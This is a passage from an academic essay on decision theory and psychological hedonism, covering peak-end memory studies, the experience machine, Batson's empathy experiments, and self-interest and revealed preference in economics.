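According to the peak-end rule, people remember an episode by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. Duration neglect is the related finding that an episode's length has little or no independent effect on how people judge it afterwards.

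In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) looked for both effects in people watching films. They showed 32 students short clips without a plot, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each of the twelve test clips had a short version and a version about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. The students moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching, and after each clip they rated its overall pleasure or discomfort.

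The sum of the peak and end of the moment-by-moment reports predicted the overall ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. (A correlation of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is none.) Once the researchers controlled for peak and end, duration had correlations of only 0.06 and −0.02 with the ratings. The longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings, about 65 on a 100-point scale against 55, but the students' discomfort also rose as the clips went on, which accounts for the difference. The longer film of waves breaking on a beach was rated less pleasant than the shorter one, 45 against 51, even though viewers on average still felt positive at the end of it.

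Fredrickson and Kahneman advise caution about the correlations near zero, because each comes from only six clips per viewer. In a second study, they asked 96 students to help assemble an unpleasant videotape that would distress its viewers as little as possible. Students who knew about this task while watching gave some weight to duration when they ranked the clips. Those who learned of it only afterwards, and ranked the clips from memory, gave duration less weight.

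A study at a Toronto hospital looked at more serious pain than clips lasting a minute or two can cause. Patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube through the bowel. Their later ratings of total pain correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration, although the examinations lasted anywhere from 4 to 69 minutes.

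Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a milder ending would change patients' memory of the examination. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which examination they were having, and the staff opened each patient's sealed instructions only when the final stage began, so they could not treat the groups differently before then.

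On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the modified ending and 2.5 without it. Patients' later ratings of total discomfort averaged 4.4 with the modified ending and 4.9 without it. In the following years, 53% of the patients with the modified ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, but this difference could easily arise by chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

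The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, though the effect is modest. It is weaker evidence that people remember more pain as less, because the modified examinations lasted only about a minute longer on average and did not differ significantly from the normal ones in length or average pain. The trial also supports duration neglect better than it supports the peak-end rule. Average pain throughout the examination predicted patients' memories better (0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the last few minutes (0.33). Like the peak-end average of two moments, the average of all moments does not depend on duration, as the bottom row of the table shows.

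Other researchers have found the peak-end effect in many settings. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the existing studies and found a large effect, stronger than that of duration. The rule holds less consistently outside the laboratory. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 130,000 reports from 1,889 people who recorded how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks and afterwards judged their happiness as a whole.

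How much the peak and end mattered depended on the question. When participants said how happy they were "in general", their best and last moments both had some influence beyond their average happiness. When the researchers asked them to estimate their average response over the four weeks, neither moment had any detectable influence. Even for the general question, average happiness alone explained 45.7% of the variation in people's answers, and adding the best and last moments raised this only to 48.1%. So people's memories of their happiness are biased but still contain a good deal of information about it.

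### Choosing the longer pain

Memories matter here because people rely on them when they choose. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the most direct test, an experiment with almost the same structure as the table. Each of 32 male students went through two trials, in either order. In the short trial, he held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for sixty seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for sixty seconds, then kept it there for another thirty while the experimenter, without telling him, warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so. He then chose which trial to repeat.

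Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. If they had been acting to minimise their pain, none would have. The students had used a dial during the trials to report their discomfort from 0 to 14, and these reports help to explain the choice. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points in the last thirty seconds, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other eleven felt little or no relief, and five of them chose it. In a repetition without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so reporting their discomfort had not produced the result.

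Most of the students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right, since it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. Most also knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. The researchers doubt that any of them would have preferred to keep his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after sixty seconds. They call the choice a mistake, which the students made because they remembered the long trial as the milder one.

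In an experiment with unpleasant noises, listeners also preferred repeating ten seconds of a loud sound followed by four seconds of a quieter one to repeating the ten loud seconds alone. People rarely make this mistake when they can compare the two episodes directly. Kahneman and colleagues report that participants almost always pick the shorter of two written records of pain when the longer one is the same record with more pain added at the end, but that most follow the peak-end rule when they judge such records one at a time.

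Evolution may explain such memories. Pain makes an animal stop what is harming it now, and the memory of pain makes it avoid the same situation later. To avoid the situation, the animal may only need to remember how bad things got. Rats that have repeatedly received electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they were longer. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, so there is no reason to expect their memories to add up pleasure correctly.

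People also mispredict pleasure when they aren't relying on a single memory. In two experiments described by Kahneman and his co-authors, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, name two sources of such errors. People underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to at the time. For instance, someone imagining life in a wheelchair may think of the accident and its immediate aftermath and pay little attention to the ordinary days that would follow.

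### Wanting and liking

In all these cases, people choose what they remember or expect to be more pleasant. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the late 1980s that motivation ("wanting") and pleasure ("liking") can diverge at a more basic level, because partly separate brain systems produce them.

Berridge measured liking in rats by their facial reactions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human infant does. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the cells that supply parts of rats' brains with dopamine, a chemical that many researchers then regarded as the brain's source of pleasure. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. Yet when sugar solution reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as other rats. Mice with unusually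 high levels of dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but did not seem to like it more. Liking appears to depend instead on small areas of the brain where opioids and related chemicals increase the facial signs of pleasure.

In a later experiment, Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats to associate the appearance of a lever with a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. Remembered pleasure cannot explain this behaviour, because the rats had never tasted salt in this state and their only memories of the water were unpleasant. Berridge and Terry Robinson explain drug addiction in a similar way. They argue that repeated use makes the wanting system more sensitive to drugs and to reminders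 of them, so addicts may feel a growing urge to take a drug they enjoy no more than before, or even less.

The distinction is now widely accepted, but researchers still disagree about how closely it matches differences in brain chemistry, particularly in humans. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that volunteers enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine levels and less after taking one that blocks dopamine's effects. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures, at least indirectly. The evidence from rats' facial expressions is also limited, because lip-licking is evidence of pleasure only if the two are as closely linked in rats as they seem to be in humans.

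Wanting in this sense is an urge that a sight or a smell can set off, whereas preference in decision theory is a ranking of options, all things considered. An addict may feel a strong urge to take a drug while preferring to stay off it. His utility function would assign a higher number to abstaining than to taking the drug, even though abstaining neither attracts him nor feels good at the time. If Berridge is right, a scientist who measured how hard someone would work for a reward, how much she enjoyed it and how she ranked it against everything else she cared about could get three different results.

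### Criticism of total pleasure as a standard

The students' choice in the cold-water experiment was a mistake only if less pain was better for them. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that their theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion for evaluating outcomes, and that this is true of some human outcomes but not all.

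Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, proposes two conditions for making that judgement with confidence. The measure would have to be comprehensive, capturing everything relevant in how the person feels at each moment. Patients who rate their pain during a colonoscopy may also be feeling fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale may miss. The episode would also have to be independent of the rest of the person's life, contributing the same amount of pleasure or pain wherever it occurred. Read cannot think of an episode that clearly meets this condition. People look forward to a party for days and remember it for years, but measurements taken on the night include neither the anticipation nor the memories. He concludes that the judgement may be safe only for a whole life, measured by methods that do not yet exist.

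The objection about independence applies to some extent even to the cold-water experiment. In the illustrative case, the longer episode adds 180 units of pain. If its milder ending spared the person more than 180 units of unpleasant recollection, the longer episode would be less painful overall. The theory permits this calculation, since Kahneman and his co-authors allow an outcome to include later episodes, such as the slide shows and stories that follow a safari. The experimenters, however, measured pain only during the time in the water. Leaving out the recollection probably matters little here, because few people brood for long over a minute of cold water, but it could matter a lot for a difficult birth or a frightening operation.

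Read also asks whether pleasure, even if we could measure it perfectly, is all that matters to a person about their own life. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, struggled throughout his career without reward, and he may have been less happy than many people with unremarkable lives. He might still have preferred his own life to theirs. Anyone who would call that preference mistaken is making a claim about what is good for a person, and no record of his feelings could establish that claim.

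### Mistakes about pleasure and the aim of pleasure

These experiments show people choosing more pain than they need to, but they do not refute psychological hedonism, because someone can want only pleasure and still fail to get as much of it as possible. The students picked the long trial because they believed it had hurt less, and they pulled their hands out of the water as soon as they were allowed to. If they had wanted nothing except to avoid pain, but had the memories that people actually have, they would have chosen the same way. The amnesic patient, too, would presumably avoid the left-hand toaster if someone put a warning label on it.

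The findings undermine the assumption that we can infer a person's pleasure from her choices, even if pleasure is all she cares about. Suppose Tom cares only about his own pleasure, and he too chooses to repeat the long trial. On the behavioural reading of decision theory, the long trial has a higher utility for him than the short one because he chose it, although it contains less pleasure and more pain. On the mentalist reading, we can say that he prefers less pain but falsely believes that the long trial involved less. His utilities for fully described outcomes may then match his pleasure, but we cannot discover this from his choice without also finding out what he believes.

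The claim that people maximise their experienced utility can therefore turn out false. Kahneman and colleagues expect it to be roughly true in many situations and badly wrong in others. They also separate it from any view about what people ultimately want. Despite the title of their paper, they say they do not endorse Bentham's picture of pleasure and pain as the "sovereign masters" of human action. Their theory concerns how to measure pleasure where pleasure matters, and a person with many other aims has a utility profile just as a hedonist does.

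Testing hedonism about motives requires cases in which mistaken memories and forecasts don't explain the choice. The person must expect less pleasure from an option and choose it anyway for the sake of something else, as Maria does when she gives up a comforting false belief for a chance to save the stranger.

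## Whether every desire aims at one's own pleasure

Psychological hedonists deny that anyone chooses as Maria does. They think she can want the stranger's recovery only as a means to her own pleasure or relief. If they are right, the three-step argument holds for human beings after all.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about every final goal, so a single exception would refute it. Joseph Butler, an English bishop who attacked hedonism in sermons published in 1726, gave the example of revenge. Someone who wants an enemy's suffering for its own sake is pursuing neither the enemy's good nor his own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* adds the desires to see great works of art preserved, to do one's duty and to obey God. If anyone has one of these desires as a final goal, hedonism is false, even if nobody is altruistic.

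### Desires that come true and feelings of satisfaction

People usually defend hedonism with a short argument:

1. Whenever we act, we act on a desire.
2. Satisfying a desire brings pleasure.
3. So we act in order to get that pleasure.

"Satisfying a desire" can mean making it come true or producing a feeling of contentment. Maria gets only the first in outcome A, where the stranger lives but she is miserable, and only the second in outcome B, where she is content although he is dead. So if step 2 is about desires coming true, it has exceptions. If it is about contentment, it is true by definition, but then step 1 gives us no reason to think that people act in order to feel content.

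We usually find out when we have got what we wanted, and we are pleased. But a regular effect of an action need not be its purpose. Someone who runs for the bus every morning always arrives out of breath, but that is not why she runs. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* makes a similar distinction about goals such as deep friendship. Even if friendship always brings happiness, it is a further claim about motives that people want friends only for the happiness.

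In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) describes a more careful version of the argument that he often hears in conversation. Getting what we want normally pleases us. The best explanation, according to the hedonist, is that we want only things we expect to give us pleasure, and that we are good at predicting which things will. Similarly, someone who orders only the dishes she expects to enjoy will usually enjoy her dinner.

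### Butler's stone

Butler explained the same observation differently. In his eleventh sermon, he argued that nobody could enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone without already having more of an appetite for the food. The pleasure depends on a prior desire, and he concluded that this desire must be for the food itself. Similarly, Maria is delighted to hear that the stranger has recovered because she wanted him to recover, while a neighbour who never cared about him feels nothing at the same news.

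Some pleasures do not fit this account, since a cool breeze or a sunset can please someone who had no desire for one. Tilley therefore limits Butler's premise to some pleasures, which is all the argument needs.

Elliott Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism concerns why they want it. A hedonist can agree that people want food and enjoy it because they wanted it, and add only that they came to want it because they expected to enjoy it. Butler showed that the desire comes before the pleasure, but that leaves open whether an expectation of pleasure comes before the desire.

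Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson built on this point in *Unto Others* (1998). As John Brunero explains, they define psychological egoism as the view that all our *ultimate* desires are directed at ourselves. An egoist can therefore accept that Maria wants the stranger to live, as long as she wants it as a means to something for herself.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that nobody can expect pleasure from a kind deed until they want to do it, because the pleasure comes from fulfilling that desire. Tilley shows that this does not follow. A man who has never given to charity may hear from colleagues that giving feels wonderful, come to want to give for that reason, and then enjoy having given. He expects the pleasure before he has the desire, even though he could not have the pleasure without it.

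Some philosophers think that Butler was attacking a cruder view, on which a desire for a watch is just a desire for the pleasure one connects with owning it. Tilley doubts that anyone has clearly defended this view in print, and he finds that Butler's argument cannot refute it without assuming its own conclusion. Anyone who held the view would read "an appetite for food" in Butler's premise as an appetite for the pleasure of food, and so would not accept that the premise mentions a desire for anything else.

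Tilley concludes that Butler's premise, if true, defeats the hedonist's inference from the pleasure of getting what we want. If Maria is pleased because her desire came true, that explains her pleasure but not how she came to have the desire. People would normally be pleased to get what they want whether their final goals were their own pleasure, other people's welfare or both. To decide between these, we need cases in which someone can have more pleasure only by giving up something else.

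### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give its users any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brains, and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, users plug in for the rest of their lives and forget that they have done so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. A person who wanted only pleasure should accept, but Nozick expected most people to refuse.

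Philosophers have mainly used the example against a different kind of hedonism, which holds that a person's wellbeing consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain. That theory is about what is good for people, while psychological hedonism is about what they want. Refusing to use the machine is more direct evidence against psychological hedonism, because if I believe the machine would give me more pleasure and still prefer my ordinary life, pleasure isn't my only final goal.

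The philosopher Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed that people refuse to enter an experience machine because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now leave. In one version, their real life would be in a maximum-security prison. In another, they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco. As the table below shows, few would leave for prison, and only half for Monaco.

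These reversed cases do not remove the bias, because for someone who has always lived in the machine, the machine is the status quo. In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to avoid the problem with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Weijers asked what it would be best for Boris to do for himself, ignoring effects on his family and friends, and a small majority of respondents chose the machine.

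In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could give this answer if Boris stood to gain enough pleasure. He therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and more than 90% of his participants chose reality. Critics object that the study did not offer the option "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist about wellbeing would give. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choices, and only one of those who chose reality said that it made no difference.

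| Study | Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 24 | 87% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for a rich life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | What is best for Boris, if the machine is more pleasant | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | What is best for Boris, if both lives are equally pleasant | 81 | 10% |

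The last two rows record opinions about what is good for Boris, so they are only indirect evidence of what anyone wants. Someone might think that entering the machine would be best for her and still refuse, just as Maria might admit that the holiday would do her more good than the gift.

The difference also affects how we interpret people's reasons. One of Weijers's participants refused the original offer because "I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a later survey by Guido Löhr wrote that they could not ignore "my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats such answers as failures to follow the instructions, since the question was meant to be about the person's own good. But as evidence about motives, these answers are what a psychological hedonist has to explain away. A study that tells participants to set their families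 aside therefore removes some of the best potential evidence against psychological hedonism.

Status quo bias does not help the psychological hedonist much either. De Brigard uses it to argue that refusals are no evidence that people value contact with reality, and he defends the same conclusion in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion. But a woman who turns down a more pleasant life because she would rather keep the one she has is not maximising her pleasure. Her refusal fits hedonism only if she expects the change itself to be unpleasant or doubts that the machine will work. Such doubts are common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's 2014 study gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as worries that the machine might break down.

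Two later studies suggest what people think they would lose. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a 2018 workshop presentation, Weijers reported that 42% of 140 Americans accepted a permanent place in a machine when asked what would be best for themselves, again ignoring the effects on others. Among another 101 who read that their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way, 68% accepted. This suggests that people refuse partly to keep their relationships. In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel better without hiding the world. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, so people seem to resist the machine partly because they don't want to lose touch with their surroundings.

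Even people who would enter Nozick's experience machine need not be hedonists. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, observes that the machine offers a rich life in which someone might still pursue truth or beauty. When she asked people about a machine that provides only pleasure, they widely rejected it.

If we take the refusals at face value, they rule out the simplest form of psychological hedonism, on which people always prefer the life they believe will be most pleasant. A hedonist can reply that people find the prospect of plugging in disturbing and refuse in order to avoid that distress. Nozick told his readers to ignore any such distress, but it might still move them, just as people put off going to the dentist even when they know that a little pain now would spare them more later. A questionnaire about an imaginary machine cannot show whether people refuse for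 this reason. Psychologists have come closer to identifying people's motives by giving them what seem to be real opportunities to help and varying what the helpers stand to gain.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent more than four decades testing whether empathy leads people to help someone in need for that person's sake. By empathy he means "an other-oriented emotional reaction to seeing someone suffer", which includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed this link in 2018 in a preregistered study with 680 participants, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But an egoist can accept the link. Perhaps empathy is unpleasant and people help to end it, or perhaps people feel empathy in the same cases in which they expect blame or guilt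 if they do nothing.

Batson calls the first explanation the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis. In-Mind's *Altruism* cites an old example from Bernard Mandeville, who explained this way why we would save an innocent baby from danger. If the hypothesis is right, people who can end their discomfort by leaving should often leave. Someone who wants the sufferer to be better off cannot satisfy that desire by leaving.

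In the best-known experiment, from 1981, students watched what they believed was live closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, performing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the video was recorded. After two trials, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether they would take her place.

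Batson and his colleagues told some students that they could leave if they declined, and told others that declining meant watching eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests either closely matched the student's own, which earlier research suggested would increase empathy, or were very different. The two hypotheses make different predictions for only one of the four resulting groups.

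| Hypothesis | Low empathy, easy escape | Low empathy, hard escape | High empathy, easy escape | High empathy, hard escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People help to end their own discomfort | Little help | Much help | **Little help** | Much help |
| Empathy makes people want the other to be better off | Little help | Much help | **Much help** | Much help |

The results matched the second row. Students who felt empathy for Elaine tended to take her place even when they were free to go. Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with a different kind of need and a different way of making escape easy or hard. But in one study they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. That result is compatible with altruism, since a person can care about Elaine for her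 own sake and still care more about avoiding severe pain.

A student who leaves the room may still expect to think about Elaine on the way home. If students with high empathy expected this and those with low empathy did not, the egoistic hypothesis would also predict the second row. E. L. Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could forget the sufferer. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed forgetting would be comparatively easy.

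Another experiment tested whether fear of disapproval explains why empathy leads people to help. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student far from home, and then invited them to spend time with her. They asked half the students to imagine how she felt and the other half to attend objectively to how she got her message across. For some students, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous forms so that nobody would know if they declined. The rest understood that both the experimenter and Janet would know. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not anyone would find out, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

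Pride and guilt are harder to rule out as motives, because people can feel them wherever they are. Batson also tested the hypotheses that empathic people help to feel good about themselves or to avoid feeling bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the evidence is against each egoistic alternative he tested, though some researchers remain unconvinced. It also describes one he did not test. Participants who believed that God could see what the sealed envelopes hid, and would punish them for neglecting Janet, would have behaved just as altruists would.

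Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different doubt in 1997, arguing that people help those with whom they feel at one, so the helper is in a sense looking after herself. They measured this feeling by asking participants to choose among pairs of more or less overlapping circles and to say how much they would use the word "we". But a person can choose heavily overlapping circles without believing that she *is* the other person. Someone who believed that she existed in two bodies would be deluded, and she would be unlikely to offer to take Elaine's place to spare her.

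Some of the remaining objections to Batson's conclusion are that the students may have helped because they wanted to comply with a norm or moral principle for its own sake, or from habit, without any final goal. Either explanation would undermine the case for altruism, but it would also contradict psychological hedonism, because hedonism implies that every student who helped was seeking a pleasant feeling or relief from an unpleasant one.

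### Choosing against one's own forecast

Batson inferred people's aims from their behaviour. In surveys published in 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones instead asked people about pairs of options, such as a job with a higher salary but less sleep and one with a lower salary but more sleep. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

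Respondents usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, as hedonists would expect. But some said they would choose the other option, and they did so too systematically for careless answers to be the whole explanation. Respondents' expectations about other things, such as their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, helped to predict their choices even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness.

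Respondents stated their own forecasts, so errors in those forecasts cannot explain the gap, and the surveys count against the claim that people always choose what they consciously expect to make them happiest. The surveys are weaker evidence about people's final goals. The choices were hypothetical, and by "happiness" a respondent may mean her satisfaction with life rather than the sum of her pleasant and unpleasant moments. The act of choosing can also affect people directly through guilt, pride and anxiety, as Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky discuss in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. A father who takes the better-paid job for his children may expect to be less happy in it and still be trying to escape the guilt of turning it down.

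### Unconscious desires for pleasure

The guilty father illustrates the hedonist's most flexible defence, which is that people may sincerely say they want their children to flourish, or want to live in the real world, and be wrong about why. In 2000 the philosopher Matthew Silverstein applied this defence to the experience machine. He argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so the wish to stay in reality comes from pursuing pleasure even when staying will bring less of it.

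Unconscious motives are possible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows for them and takes an agent's utility function to represent her true motives, whatever she believes them to be. People can be wrong when they say that they acted for a friend's sake, but a cynic can also be wrong when he says that he helps only because it makes him feel good.

Almost any single act can be explained by selfish motives. Batson and Shaw (1991) consider people who gave up their places in a rescue craft and died. Perhaps they wanted to escape guilt and shame, or hoped for praise or a reward in the next life, or did not realise that they would die. Each explanation implies a prediction. If fear of shame explains the sacrifice, such sacrifices should be rarer when nobody will know who stayed behind. If hope of a reward in the next life explains it, unbelievers should be less willing to make it. Batson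 looked for such predictions and checked them. This method can also test for unconscious motives, because it doesn't rely on what people say about themselves.

The same method applies to Maria. A hedonist might say that she pays for the stranger's operation to stop the distress she feels at the thought of letting the stranger die. Suppose she were offered a free, harmless pill that would end the distress at once and leave her cheerful. If relief is her final goal, she should take the pill and keep the £5,000. If she refuses the pill and pays for the operation, relief was not her final goal. Stocks's experiment was a mild version of this test, since his participants thought they could forget the sufferer without helping.

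The hedonist may answer that the thought of taking the pill distresses Maria even more. That could be true, and we could test it. She might report the distress or show physical signs of it, and she should then accept a pill that removed this distress too. But if the hedonist infers a new and stronger feeling from every refusal, with no other evidence, then no observation could count against his theory, just as none could count against decision theory if we could redescribe outcomes without limit.

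Distress may also cause a desire without being what the desire is about. The pleasant thought of a glass of wine may make someone want to drink the wine, and she will not be content just to go on thinking about it. Similarly, a pang of sympathy may make Maria want the stranger to live. Hedonists often move from the plausible claim that feelings help produce our desires to the much stronger claim that all our desires are for feelings.

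Sober and Wilson think that no traditional philosophical argument refutes hedonism, so they offer an evolutionary one, which Lemos (2004) examines in detail in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*. Natural selection favours parents who look after their children. A parent who wants her child to be safe needs only to notice that the child is in danger in order to help. A purely hedonistic parent must also expect that helping will feel better than not helping, and she won't help when she doesn't expect this. Wanting the child to be safe therefore looks more reliable, so evolution has probably produced parents with that desire. Stephen Stich criticised this argument in 2007, and Armin Schulz defended it in 2011. It gives some reason to expect final goals other than pleasure, but how much depends on how often a hedonistic parent would fail to expect that helping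 will feel better. If her child's crying always distresses her, and she never doubts that comforting the child will relieve her distress, she may be just as dependable.

A careful hedonist can still hold that our only final goals are pleasant feelings and relief from unpleasant ones, that these include feelings at the moment of choice, and that we are often unaware of pursuing them. None of the experiments strictly refutes this view. But the observation that people enjoy getting what they want does not support it, and when researchers have tested whether a specific feeling explains empathic helping, the results have mostly counted against that explanation. Even if the view were true, it would not fully repair the three-step argument, because it would be a contingent fact about human beings, and the argument's conclusion is about rational agents in general.

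A weaker but more promising view is that past pleasure and reward shape which final goals we acquire, without being what those goals are about. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) argue that people can learn, through reward, to want others to be well for its own sake. They consider such desires altruistic in content, even though the learning process that produced them evolved because it benefited the learner. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds will cross a room, unprompted and without reward, to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped. Earlier praise may have taught them to do this, but a child who has learned to care about others this way may still grow into someone like Maria, whose utility function ranks the stranger's recovery above her own peace of mind.

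## Whether rationality requires self-interest

Someone who says that rational agents must be selfish may mean that generous choices are inconsistent, so no utility function can represent them. Maria's choices are consistent, but she is invented, and real people's generous choices might not be. Economists have tested whether they are. Or the speaker may mean that generous choices can be consistent but still unreasonable, because rationality requires each of us to pursue our own good. This view, called rational egoism, is about what people ought to do, so experiments on how they actually choose cannot settle it.

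### Self-interest in economic theory

In 1881 Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self ...". He did not believe this of people in general. On the same page, he suggested that a real person may be neither a pure egoist nor a pure utilitarian, and may count other people's happiness as some fraction of his own. Later in the book he put such people into his theory. Suppose that X is bargaining with someone, and that P is X's own pleasure and Π the other person's. A purely economic X tries to maximise P. An X with some sympathy tries to maximise

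P + λΠ,

where λ is his coefficient of sympathy. If λ is 0.5, X would give up 3 units of pleasure to bring the other person 8, because 0.5 × 8 = 4, but he would not give up 5. Edgeworth thought that such sympathy already affected domestic bargains and might one day affect political ones. His self-interested agent was a simplification for war and trade, where he expected moral feeling to have little force.

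Edgeworth called P the utility of X, but an economist today would use P + λΠ as X's utility function, because X's choices maximise that sum.

The English economist Philip Wicksteed argued in 1910 that even trade does not require self-interest. Suppose that Maria and Tom each sell a car. Maria needs the money for the stranger's operation, and Tom wants it for himself, but both take the highest offer. In Wicksteed's view, both sales are economic simply because neither seller is acting for the buyer's sake. Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations* reproduces the passage in which he calls this feature "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". A trader disregards the other party's interests but may be acting for anyone else's benefit, so a hard bargain is poor evidence of a selfish aim.

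Wicksteed did not think that business is usually impersonal, and he called the businessman who only grabs as much as he can largely "a fancy portrait". In *Business and the Economic Nexus*, a chapter of *The Common Sense of Political Economy*, he observes that a doctor or tailor has to study what a customer wants, and so tends to develop a real interest in the customer's welfare. The customer has less occasion to care about the tailor, because he never learns what purposes his money will serve. Dealings can also breed resentment, as they often do between employers and workers. People's feelings about their work can also differ from their feelings about its purpose. An engineer may love designing torpedoes but deplore the policy they serve, while a clerk at a charity may find his work tedious but think it important.

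Lionel Robbins took a similar view of economics as a whole in his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He argued that economists need to assume only that people rank the possible uses of scarce things. Economists take the ranking as given and do not ask why people have it. The people they study can be egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, and are most likely mixtures of all four. A shopper may pay a little more for bread because she cares about the baker's happiness, and her choice fits the theory as well as a bargain hunter's does. Robbins admitted that Jevons and Edgeworth had appealed to hedonism, but he thought their theory did not depend on it. His evidence was that Carl Menger and other economists in Vienna had developed the same theory of value without hedonistic assumptions.

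### How choices can conflict

Robbins assumed that altruists have a stable ranking. Economists can check this with the theory of revealed preference, which grew out of Samuelson's work on demand. The theory lets them tell from a person's choices whether any ranking could have produced them.

Suppose Rosa has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. In the first round, a token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she passes it on, so she gives up 3 points for each point the stranger receives. In the second round, a token is worth 1 point to her and 3 to the stranger, so she gives up only a third of a point for each point the stranger receives. Rosa passes 35 tokens in the first round, which leaves her with 15 points and the stranger with 35. In the second, she passes only 5, which leaves her with 35 points and the stranger with 15.

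These choices conflict. When each token was worth three points to Rosa and one to the stranger, she chose 15 points for herself and 35 for the stranger. She could have had 35 for herself and 15 for the stranger with 35/3 + 15 tokens, or about 27 of her 40, and used the other 13 to give both of them more. When each token was worth one point to her and three to the stranger, she chose 35 for herself and 15 for the stranger, although 15 and 35 would have taken only 15 + 35/3 tokens, again about 27. If her utility rises when both people get more, her choices imply both u(15, 35) > u(35, 15) and u(35, 15) > u(15, 35), which no function can satisfy.

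Outcome A is directly revealed preferred to outcome B if someone chose A when she could have afforded B. It is indirectly revealed preferred to B if a chain of such choices leads from A to B, for instance if she chose A over C in one round and C over B in another. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, she never chooses B when A would have cost less than her whole budget. Someone who is indifferent between A and B may choose either when both would use up the budget.

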